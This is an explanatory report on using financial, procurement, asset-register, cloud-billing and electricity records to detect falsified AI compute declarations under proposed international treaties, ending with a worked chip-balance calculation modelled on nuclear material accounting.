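# Finance, procurement and asset records as evidence of falsified AI compute declarations

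## Compute declarations and the staff who handle the money

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which makes it one of the few ingredients of AI that governments might be able to count. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would require states and companies to make compute declarations, which are formal statements to a verifying body of their AI chips, data centres or training runs.

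Financial records are one place to look for signs that a compute declaration is false. An organisation that buys chips has to order them, pay for them and enter them in its books. The staff who do that work may know nothing about AI, but they might notice that spending on chips, cloud capacity or electricity is far higher than the declared compute would require.

No AI treaty with compute declarations is in force as of December 2026. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still treated international AI agreements as a matter for the future. The closest thing in operation is a narrow US requirement that data centres with a particular approval under export rules keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

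### What a declaration would contain

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) described the basic idea as a hypothetical duty of "AI chip accounting", under which states would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of their most advanced AI chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a much fuller version as a draft treaty, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would receive the declarations. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

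The draft measures the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that AI chips use. The draft also measures quantities of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed, and it sets the speed of one H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second.

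Any set of chips would have to be declared if it exceeded 16 H100-equivalents or had more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that threshold by accident. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to inventory every cluster above that size, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

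A state would also have to announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The technical body could demand chain-of-custody records, which log who held the chips at each step. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

Separate rules would cover how the chips are used. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would first have to report it through their state and include the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Operators of declared clusters might also have to declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them as a check.

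The register does not have to list a price, a seller or a date of purchase, so anyone comparing it with a set of accounts would have to match quantities, chip types and serial numbers. Inspectors could make this comparison because the draft gives them access to records as well as buildings.

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several of them. Outright bans on training begin at 10^24 FLOP in the Scher draft, at 10^25 in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in those of Anthony Aguirre and of Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti's group would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s, and Aguirre for clusters above 10^18, or roughly 1,000. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $3 million and $30 million. The threshold therefore also determines how large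 a purchase someone would have to hide.

Under the Scher draft, companies would report their clusters to their own government, which would compile the register for the treaty body. A company might deceive its government, or a government might deceive everyone else, perhaps with the company's help. A worried employee could turn to a domestic authority if only the company were lying, but if the government were lying too, she would be informing on her own state.

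### Four kinds of falsehood

Financial records are better suited to exposing chips left out of a declaration than any other falsehood, because someone had to supply the chips and someone had to pay for them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, and compare them with the declared clusters. They expect that even classified government programmes obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point.

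Financial evidence is most useful for mid-sized clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities of around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 can be cooled by the kind of air-cooled chiller used on hospitals and supermarkets. Yet those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, and by Scher and colleagues' calculations they could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. Staff in most accounts departments would probably notice a purchase that large, though perhaps not in a department that handles billions of dollars of chip orders a year.

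The obvious weakness is that the chips may never have passed through the declaring organisation's books. Another company may have bought them, or a smuggler may have supplied them. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. A state that makes its own chips could also supply a secret project without an ordinary sale.

An organisation could falsely report that chips it once declared have been sold or scrapped, to get them off the register while it goes on using them. Financial records could reveal this in some cases. A real sale brings in cash from a buyer, and a real disposal usually ends insurance, maintenance and power costs. If the proceeds never arrive, or the costs continue, the records don't fit the reported sale or disposal.

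A false claim that chips were scrapped is harder to detect than a false claim that they were sold, because old hardware fetches little and nobody expects a large payment. But even a false sale can be backed by a real bank transfer if the buyer is a friendly company. The draft's rule that chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction would prevent much of this, but only for chips that were already on the register.

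An operator might declare every chip but misdescribe what the chips do or how hard they work. The purchase records would show nothing wrong. Electricity bills could expose the crudest version, in which a hall full of chips declared as switched off draws power around the clock, but they would do little to separate permitted from forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors facing a determined state could classify what chips are doing even from direct measurements of power, which are far more detailed than a monthly bill.

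Finance staff might notice a declared purpose that makes no business sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Someone in the accounts department would know whether the company had weather customers or a budget for weather research. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a similar check for chip exports, in which the seller compares a customer's declared use with the customer's line of business. They rate its effectiveness as low.

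Financial records are weakest as evidence when a company omits training runs from its declaration or understates their size. A company that rents computing power is billed for each block of time, so an unexplained block might stand out, but a company that owns its chips gets no separate bill for a run. Under the Scher draft's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish it in under three hours, and the electricity used would not be noticeable in the monthly bill.

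Scher and Thiergart propose a different kind of bookkeeping, called compute accounting. A data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, let outsiders verify the entries, and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Finance staff could play a limited part by confirming how many chips the company owned or rented in the period, since an error in that total would make the rest of the calculation wrong.

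### Who sees what

Six occupations matter here.

- Accounts staff record what the organisation owes and pay its suppliers.
- Buyers, also called procurement staff, choose suppliers, agree prices and place orders.
- Asset managers keep the asset register, the organisation's list of the equipment it owns, with cost, location, serial number and date of disposal.
- Internal auditors are employees who test whether the organisation's own controls work and report what they find to its leadership.
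- External auditors come from an independent firm and give an opinion on the accounts, looking for errors large enough to matter to the people who read them.
- Bankers move and lend the money, and in many countries must report suspicious payments to the authorities.

A finance insider is an employee or contractor who handles spending, purchasing, asset records or audit. This includes everyone on the list except the bankers. The bankers' knowledge counts as financial intelligence, which is information about an organisation's payments that banks and governments gather from outside it.

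If a company pays $31 million for a thousand chips, its bank can see the payer, payee, amount and date. An accounts clerk can see from the invoice that the money bought servers of a certain model. The asset manager knows which building the servers went to, or notices that nobody has told her.

By searching bank records, a government can check the payments of thousands of organisations at once without any employee having to risk a career. But the search relies heavily on names. If the company buys through a shell company, which has little business of its own and holds assets or makes purchases for someone else, the bank's records may show no link to an AI developer. Somebody inside the parent company still had to fund the shell company, and the parent's books should include that transfer, under whatever description its managers chose. An insider may be able to connect the shell company's purchases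 to the parent, but she may equally have handled the transfer as one routine payment among hundreds and have no reason to think about it again.

### A thin literature

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have given this very little space. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has a few sentences on financial intelligence, one of ten methods it lists and one that it says a state could use without the suspected state's consent. Banks could be required to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, while governments compared the results with customs data. The paper cites the US system of suspicious activity reports as a precedent. One such report led investigators in the early 2010s to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The paper says that shell corporations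 could be used to evade the method, but it offers no specific answer to them.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found financial intelligence in only two, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. Satellite surveillance appeared in six and whistleblower protection in five. They classed financial intelligence as a way to control the supply of new chips, not as a way to find hidden ones. That seems too narrow, because the invoice for a chip bought three years ago may still be on file.

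The count slightly understates the interest in financial intelligence. The Scher draft gets no mark for it, although its commentary suggests using sales records and other financial information from chip distributors. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends forensic accounting and suggests that a governing body could audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed compute purchases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives financial intelligence one line in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms, as a way to detect chip rentals or hiring.

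The same catalogue borrows from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes the chief executives and chief financial officers of US companies personally certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions sign a similar statement that no forbidden research is under way. He judges this cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Avellar and Grunewald are about as cautious about checks of export documents, which they rate low in effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect these checks to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

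The case for finance insiders rests more on the role these proposals give insiders in general. Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it could help foreign verifiers find. They rate satellites as no help below 1,000 H100-equivalents, but give supply-chain tracking and whistleblowers the top rating for clusters as small as 16. These ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real declaration. Their treaty would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report concealed chips or falsified declarations, and would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports. They list AI researchers, data-centre operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians among the people investigators might interview, but do not mention accountants.

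## The records left by buying chips, cloud capacity and electricity

Suppose a company orders 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers of eight chips each, for about $31 million. The order leaves traces in at least nine kinds of record between the first budget request and the removal of the last server. Some records list the number of servers and an address, while others show only a sum of money. An inspector could compare a delivery record directly with the register that Scher and colleagues propose, but she would have to convert a bank transfer into an estimated number of chips before comparing it.

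### From the budget request to the scrap dealer

An order of this size normally begins with a request for capital spending. The manager who wants the servers writes a business case, planning staff in the finance department check it against the budget, and senior executives approve it. The business case is one of the few financial documents that state what the chips are for, and it often names a site. Planning staff could spot a problem before any hardware arrives, such as a budget for fitting out a building that the company's declaration omits. But companies often change or cancel budgets, so an approved request is only evidence that the company intended to buy the servers.

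A buyer then sends the supplier a purchase order with the model, quantity, unit price and delivery address. Avellar and Grunewald describe some customers buying from Nvidia itself, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from a large and scattered network of resellers. An accounts clerk may not recognise the supplier's name, but anyone who looked up the model number on the order would learn that these were AI servers. Many customers have their servers sent first to a specialist firm that assembles them into racks, so a delivery address missing from the declaration may have an innocent explanation.

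When the servers arrive, warehouse staff count them and enter a goods receipt. They often scan serial numbers, but usually those of the servers and not of the chips inside. Records of newer equipment can be even less detailed, because one rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system holds 72 chips and may be recorded as a single item. Even so, a warehouse worker who has seen the boxes at an undeclared site has better evidence than almost anyone else in the supply chain.

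Before paying a supplier's invoice, accounts staff carry out a three-way match, checking that the purchase order, the goods receipt and the invoice agree. If the company ordered 125 servers, received 120 and was billed for 125, the match fails and someone has to find out why. In large companies, software does the matching and refers only the mismatches to a person.

The three-way match protects a company against paying for things it did not order or receive, but it does very little to expose a false compute declaration. If managers properly order, receive and pay for 1,000 undeclared chips, all three documents agree and the software approves the payment without anyone looking at it. The company's books conflict only with the declaration, which most accounts staff would have no reason to have read.

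The match helps when managers try to disguise the purchase. The clerk gets an exception if the order describes cooling equipment but the invoice lists GPU servers. She also gets one if the company is billed for servers that went to somebody else, because there is no goods receipt. A manager would then have to tell her to pay anyway, and most accounting systems log who overrode the check. Managers could avoid this by forging the missing document, which a later section covers.

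Treasury staff, who manage the company's cash, release the payment, and their records show little more than the bank's. Suppliers of scarce chips may want a deposit months before delivery, so the company can pay long before it has those chips to declare.

Because the servers will last for years, accountants enter them in the asset register and spread the $31 million over their expected life, which is called depreciation. Over five years, the servers would add $6.2 million a year to the company's costs. Until the servers are ready for use, accountants usually hold the cost in a separate account for unfinished projects, where it is not depreciated and may be identified only by a project name.

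The asset register is probably the best single record to compare with a declaration, because it covers everything the company owns rather than a single purchase. Registers vary in detail. One company may list every server with its serial number and rack position, while another may record a whole cluster on one line. They also become inaccurate over time. Asset managers use the term "ghost" assets for equipment that is on the register but can't be found, and "zombie" assets for equipment that is in the building but not on the register. Well-run companies physically count their equipment from time to time to catch these errors.

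The values in the register are a poor guide to computing power. After five years the accountants value the 1,000 chips at or near zero, yet the chips run as fast as they did when new. Anyone who searched only for valuable equipment would miss them. Maintenance contracts can help, because they often list the serial numbers of the equipment that the supplier has agreed to support.

A company that insures its property normally gives its broker a schedule of values for each address, and an extra $31 million at a site declared as an ordinary warehouse would stand out. The schedule rarely gives the number of chips. It may also not exist for the sites an inspector most wants to check, because some very large companies bear much of the risk themselves and many governments do not insure their own property. A company's tax staff produce a similar list in the many US states that tax business equipment,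 usually with the cost, year of purchase and county.

The company sells or scraps the servers at the end of their life. An asset manager arranges the collection, a recycling firm typically issues a certificate that lists serial numbers and confirms that any data was destroyed, and an accountant removes the servers from the asset register. If a company told inspectors it had scrapped the chips but kept them on the register and went on depreciating them, its books would contradict what it told the inspectors.

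The table shows what each record normally contains, though practice varies between companies.

| Record | Who handles it | Quantity | Serial numbers | Location | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Planning staff, executives | Planned | No | Often | Yes |
| Purchase order | Buyers | Yes | No | Delivery address | Yes |
| Goods receipt | Warehouse staff | Yes | Often, by server | Yes | Rarely |
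| Invoice | Accounts staff | Yes | Sometimes | Delivery address | Yes |
| Payment | Treasury staff, bank | No | No | No | Yes |
| Asset register | Asset managers, accountants | Usually | Often, by server or rack | Yes | Yes |
| Depreciation entry | Accountants | No | No | No | Yes |
| Insurance schedule | Insurance manager, broker | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Disposal record | Asset managers, recycler | Yes | Usually | Collection address | Yes |

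The supplier has its own version of several of these records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors of chip exports take a random sample of chips and follow each through the paperwork, from the manufacturer's contract through shipping manifests to the intake records of the building that received it. They suggest sampling because they think following every chip through so many resellers and countries would be infeasible. An inspector with the same access could start from the supplier's sales and look for the matching goods receipts, which would help if the buyer had kept a purchase out of its own books.

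### Compute that a company rents

A company that rents 1,000 chips from a cloud provider gets a monthly invoice for chip-hours. The invoice lists the type of chip, the price and usually the region, but no serial numbers or street address. A large customer's detailed bill can run to millions of lines. The accounts clerk sees the total, and a specialist in cloud costs breaks it down by team or project.

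That specialist can see how much computing the company did, which no purchase record shows. If the company declares that it ran only small training jobs in March, and its bill shows 1,000 H100s working on one project for the whole month, she can spot the conflict without knowing how to train a model. But she would need to see the declaration and know that the project was training a model, not serving customers.

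Many large customers reserve cloud capacity for a year or more at a lower hourly price. The contract states how many chips the provider will keep available, so it is good evidence of how much compute the customer could use. It is weaker evidence of actual use, because the customer pays for the reserved chips whether or not they run. If the customer pays in advance, its accountants record the prepayment as an asset and reduce it each month as the provider delivers the service. A customer that declared no rented compute would have trouble explaining a monthly reduction of, for example, $2 million.

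Cloud credits leave less evidence than cash payments. A cloud provider may buy shares in an AI developer and pay partly in credits for its own services. When the developer uses the credits, the provider's systems record the chip-hours as usual, but the amount due may be zero. The bank then has no payment to record, and the staff who pay bills may not see the transaction either. The lawyers and senior finance staff who negotiated the investment would know about the credits, and so would the accountant who records the cost as the developer uses them.

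In other deals, the investor pays cash and the developer agrees to spend much of it with the investor. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported finding such commitments in the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. The bank sees these payments, but to anyone who looks only at net cash, most of the money seems to go out and come straight back.

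Rented compute may appear in a customer's accounts as a lease or as an ordinary running cost. Under both US and international accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset, meaning the customer gets nearly all the benefit from the asset and decides how and for what purpose to use it. If a provider sets aside 1,000 particular chips for one customer and cannot freely swap them for others, the customer may have to show a lease on its balance sheet. If the provider can supply the same service from any suitable machines, the customer records a running cost. The computing power could be identical in both cases, and someone who checks a declaration only against owned equipment would miss it in both.

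A data centre lease usually gives the address, the start date and the electrical capacity in megawatts, and leaves the tenant to install its own servers. The property staff who manage the lease could notice that the company rents ten megawatts at a site where its declared chips would use only one, but they would have to ask someone else whether the other nine were in use.

### A data centre in another company's accounts

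AI companies increasingly finance data centres through special purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to finance or own one project. Most are lawful, and their owners disclose many publicly, but they can divide one site among several sets of accounts.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a well-documented case. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to develop it with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, at an estimated total cost of about $27 billion. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Meta contributed the land and unfinished construction, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The funds raised part of their share by selling debt to the asset manager PIMCO and other bond investors.

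Meta will rent the whole campus from the venture once it is built, on four-year leases with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap.

Each party's accountants record a different part of the project. The venture's accountants record the buildings, the construction bills and the rent. Blue Owl's record an investment and the income from it, and a bondholder's record little more than a loan and its interest payments. Meta's accountants removed the land and unfinished buildings from the company's balance sheet and recorded a 20% stake in the venture. When the leases begin, they will add them to the balance sheet, but they need to count only the years for which Meta is reasonably certain to stay. A reader of Meta's balance sheet could therefore greatly underestimate the scale of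 the campus.

The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, which suggests that Meta will buy the servers, including their chips, separately. If so, they will appear in Meta's own purchase orders and asset register. Meta also manages the construction and the property for the venture, so its staff will know the site well. The venture makes the building harder to find in Meta's accounts, but it does little to hide the compute.

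Some vehicles also own the chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was arranging a $20 billion vehicle to buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI. Under such an arrangement, the developer's asset register does not list the chips and its accounts show only a lease. But investors who lend against chips usually want to know which ones they could seize, so the loan or the lease is likely to include a schedule of equipment. That schedule might be more exact than the asset register of a company that bought its chips outright.

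A treaty would also have to settle who declares such a site. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to inventory the clusters on its territory, whoever owns them. If a government only asked companies to report what they own, the tenant and the vehicle might each leave the chips for the other to declare.

### Electricity and fuel

An electricity bill lists the account holder, the address, the energy used that month and usually the highest demand in any short interval. Facilities staff check the readings and accounts staff pay the bill. Neither group learns from it how many chips there are, or whether the electricity powered chips at all.

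With cooling, 1,000 H100s under heavy load draw about 1.5 megawatts, or roughly 1.1 million kilowatt-hours a month. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) equates 100 megawatts with about 80,000 American households, so the 1,000 chips would use about as much electricity as 1,200 homes. A bill that size would be hard to explain as that of an office or a storage warehouse. At a site that already uses 100 megawatts, the usual threshold for a "hyperscale" data centre, the same chips would add only 1.5% to the bill, an increase that might be attributed to extra cooling in a hot month.

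The amount on an electricity bill is a less reliable guide to power use than the meter reading. Utilities that build new lines and power stations for data centres increasingly charge a minimum whether or not the customer uses the power. Under rules that Ohio's regulators approved in July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio charges large new data centres for at least 85% of the energy they say they need. A company that had switched off a hall of servers could therefore go on paying almost as much as before, and anyone who saw only the payments might wrongly suspect that the servers were still running.

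A company signs long-term power contracts years before the bills arrive. If it wants a large connection, it has to tell the utility where the site will be and how many megawatts it needs, often before it has ordered any chips. Its energy buyers would therefore know about a planned site before almost anyone in accounts. The contracts can mislead, because many companies sign agreements with wind or solar farms that never send power to their buildings. In a purely financial agreement, one side pays the other the difference between a fixed price and the market price, and the company buys its electricity elsewhere. An inspector who added up every power contract would count some sites twice and infer others that do not exist.

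Companies that cannot get a large enough grid connection sometimes generate their own power, usually with gas turbines. The utility's meter then misses much of the site's consumption. The gas supplier's invoice shows the delivery address and the volume, and an engineer could estimate the electricity generated from that volume and the turbines' efficiency. The company may also have invoices for renting the turbines. Diesel is a smaller clue. Most data centres keep diesel generators for emergencies and burn little fuel outside tests, so weekly tanker deliveries would suggest that the site was running on its generators.

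Tenants in a shared data centre may never see a utility bill. The landlord receives it and charges each tenant either for metered use or a flat rate for reserved capacity. With a flat rate, the tenant's accounts show the same charge every month regardless of how much the chips are used, and the landlord may be the only one who knows how much electricity the tenant used.

Outside authorities see some of this, but mostly for very large sites. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a US bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Fifty megawatts would power about 33,000 H100s, so the bill would not cover the mid-sized clusters where finance insiders could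 add the most information.

### Auditing what cloud providers supply

Avellar and Grunewald have the most developed proposal for using billing records to check compute. They propose a "compute provisioning audit", in which a cloud provider would calculate how much computing it had supplied to each large customer and report the total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, or to an accredited auditor. They designed the audit for a rule that does not yet exist, under which foreign cloud providers could buy US chips only if they limited the total FLOP they sold to certain customers.

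The provider would first collect three kinds of record for every customer: logs of which machines it had allocated, bills, and measurements of use such as power draw, where it has them. It would then apply a formula:

Compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the customer's work achieves. Finally, the provider would add up the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs and check that the total matched the chip-hours billed.

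Utilisation is difficult to establish because bills do not show it. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. At 30% utilisation, it gives about 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers that could not measure utilisation assume a default figure or infer one from power use. The choice of default could then determine whether the customer appeared to have broken the rules. An auditor would do better to treat the chip-hours as the firm evidence and the FLOP figure as a range.

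A customer could also split its work among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Avellar and Grunewald think providers would probably need to pool information, much as US banks may share details of suspected money laundering. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it.

The proposal is also weak against a dishonest provider, because it compares the provider's logs with the provider's own bills, and a customer left out of both would go undetected. The customer's books offer a partly independent test, since its accounts staff would have received and paid an invoice. The two companies would have to falsify their records in the same way, and finance insiders at either one might notice. The test does not help when a company runs its AI research on its own cloud, where the only record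 may be an internal charge between departments.

### The US rule of November 2026

The United States has since begun to regulate rented compute directly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that US export controls used to let a foreign data centre rent its chips to customers in countries where importing them required a licence. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changed this for large volumes of compute.

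Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to capacity at any one time, not total FLOP, and a data centre that rented out the 1,000 chips in the example would exceed it.

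According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created new record-keeping duties. The rule amends part 762 of the export regulations, which covers record-keeping, but neither the agency's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a new duty to keep purchase records or chip inventories. According to the summary, the rule does require data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their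 customers. It also adds a reporting condition for exports that would otherwise need a licence, when they go to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to keep better records, even without a specific order. An operator cannot tell whether it has passed the threshold unless it knows how many chips each customer can use and who ultimately owns that customer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already required applicants for some chip export licences to list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

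Inventory logs are still the obvious gap in these records. Avellar and Grunewald noted before the November rule that the general record-keeping requirement did not cover them, and that the agency's own data showed how many chips had been shipped to a customer over time but not how many were still there. They suggest requiring other companies to keep the logs that data centres with special "validated end user" approval already have to keep. Checking an asset register against such a log would be close to what a treaty inspector would want to do.

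### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree and explaining every difference. Most differences turn out to be harmless, and reconciling a compute declaration would probably turn up many of these.

Timing would cause a large share of the mismatches between accounts and declarations. A company might pay a deposit in January and receive the servers in June. For five months its books would show millions of dollars spent on chips that it had correctly left off its declaration, because the supplier still had them. Declarations and accounts may also cover different periods, so a delivery made soon after one update of the treaty register might not appear in the register until the next one.

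Chips can also sit in storage for a long time after they arrive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. A company in that situation would have far more chips on its asset register than its electricity bill implied. The agreement would determine whether the company had to declare stored chips, and a company could misread the rule in good faith.

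Broken parts would explain only small differences in quantity. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 AI chips each year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year. It could plausibly describe 20 extra chips as spares, but 300 would need a better explanation. Replacements affect serial numbers more, because each one makes the declared list slightly out of date even when the total is right.

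A supplier may bundle servers, networking, storage, installation and several years of support into one price, and the invoice may describe it all as the second phase of a computing project. Two orders for the same number of chips could then differ by millions of dollars, so an estimate of the number of chips based on the total could be badly wrong. The next section deals with this problem.

Shared sites make it unclear who owns which chips. A landlord's electricity bill may cover six tenants, some of whom run ordinary websites. A company may keep its servers in another company's building, which puts the chips on one firm's asset register and the power on the other's bill. If both firms declare the chips, the total counts them twice. A subsidiary may also have declared chips under its own name, which an employee of the parent company might not recognise.

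An employee who notices one mismatch can rarely rule out all of these explanations herself, but each should leave its own evidence. A delayed delivery has shipping documents, a spare chip has a record of the failed one it replaced, and stored servers take up warehouse space that somebody pays for. A mismatch becomes much more suspicious when the company offers an innocent explanation but the documents that should support it are missing.

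### Who could see enough to notice

A well-run company has different people order goods, confirm their arrival and approve the payment, because one person doing all three could easily invent a purchase and keep the money. This practice, known as division or segregation of duties, helps prevent theft, but it also means that each person knows only part of the purchase.

In the example, the buyer knows the company ordered 125 servers but may not know whether they arrived. The warehouse worker knows which building they arrived at but not what they cost. The accounts clerk sees three matching documents, and the facilities manager sees that the building uses more power than last year. None of them knows what the company declared, because lawyers or government-relations staff probably wrote the declaration. A treaty could fix part of this cheaply by requiring someone in finance, whose job is to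 explain such differences, to reconcile the asset register with the declaration and sign the result.

A few employees see more of a group's finances than most. Consolidation accountants, for example, combine the accounts of all the companies in a group and cancel out the transactions between them. If the parent has lent $31 million to an obscure subsidiary, they have to find the same loan in the subsidiary's books. They can see that the subsidiary spent the money on equipment, but they normally receive only totals for each company, which would not identify the equipment as AI chips.

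Treasury staff see nearly all the cash, including deposits, loans and guarantees to special purpose vehicles, so they would learn early about a large payment to a chip supplier. But they would miss compute that the company obtained with credits, and they may learn very little about what a payment to a reseller or a subsidiary bought.

Internal auditors are in the best position to detect a false declaration, because they can usually ask any department for its records and count the servers themselves. They could compare the purchase orders, asset register and power bills with the declaration. But their audit plan covers the whole company, and they may not look at data-centre equipment for several years unless someone asks them to. Senior managers and a board committee usually approve that plan, and they may include the people who decided to leave the chips out of the declaration.

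The chief financial officer can see everything these three groups see, and in all but the largest companies she would be hard to deceive about a purchase of this size, so anyone planning to hide the chips would probably need her help. She might move the project into a subsidiary with its own small accounts team, so that buyers, clerks and asset managers elsewhere in the company never handled its paperwork. The consolidation accountants would still have to include the subsidiary's accounts, unless she persuaded them that the company did not control it.

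## Converting spending into computing power and comparing it with a declaration

Nuclear inspectors use a simple calculation to check whether a plant still has all the uranium or plutonium it should have. Under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the plant's operator takes the amount found at the last stocktake, adds what has arrived since and subtracts what has left. The operator then compares the result with the amount found at the next stocktake, and inspectors check the figures. They call the difference between the two amounts "material unaccounted for".

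The US Department of Energy's reference page *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical stock at the end.

An inspector could do almost the same sum for AI chips:

Expected stock = opening stock + purchases and transfers in − disposals and transfers out

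Gap = expected stock − declared stock

In the nuclear version, the last term is the material the operator measures at the end of the period, while in the chip balance it is whatever the company has declared. A positive gap means the company's books imply more chips than it declared. A negative gap means it declared chips that nobody seems to have paid for. That is also worth investigating, because the chips may have come from a smuggler, or the company may be declaring chips that don't exist so that it can later pretend to scrap them.

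The result depends heavily on the opening stock. If a company left 20,000 chips it already owned out of its first declaration, the figures could still balance perfectly every year afterwards. Inspectors would want to work out the first opening stock from several years of old purchase records, or count the chips themselves.

### An invented company

Suppose inspectors counted 60,000 H100-equivalents at a company at the start of the year. During the year, the company spent $2.85 billion on AI servers and scrapped 5,000 H100-equivalents. It now declares that it has 100,000.

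To convert the spending into a number of chips, the inspector needs a price. The cost model in *Who Pays for Thinking?* (October 2026), a paper on cloud billing, assumes that an eight-chip server costs $285,000, or about $35,600 per chip, and draws 10.2 kilowatts, which matches Nvidia's H100 systems. At that price, the company bought 10,000 servers containing 80,000 H100s.

60,000 + 80,000 − 5,000 = 135,000 expected

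135,000 − 100,000 = 35,000 missing from the declaration

The missing chips would have cost about $1.25 billion.

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. Suppose that uncertainty about it gives the estimate of 80,000 chips a standard error of 15%, or 12,000 chips. About two-thirds of such estimates would fall within one standard error of the truth. The gap of 35,000 chips is then about 2.9 standard errors.

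The IAEA typically treats a gap in nuclear material accounting as significant if it exceeds two or three standard errors, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. If measurement error were the only cause of gaps, about 95% of them would fall within two standard errors and 99.7% within three. The invented company would fail the first test, which allows a gap of 24,000 chips, and narrowly pass the second, which allows 36,000. Neither test gives the probability that the company cheated, because that also depends on how common cheating is.

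### What a chip cost in 2026

A standard error of 15% is optimistic if the inspector does not know which chips the company bought or what else the price included. Published prices from 2025 and 2026 give very different gaps for the same $2.85 billion.

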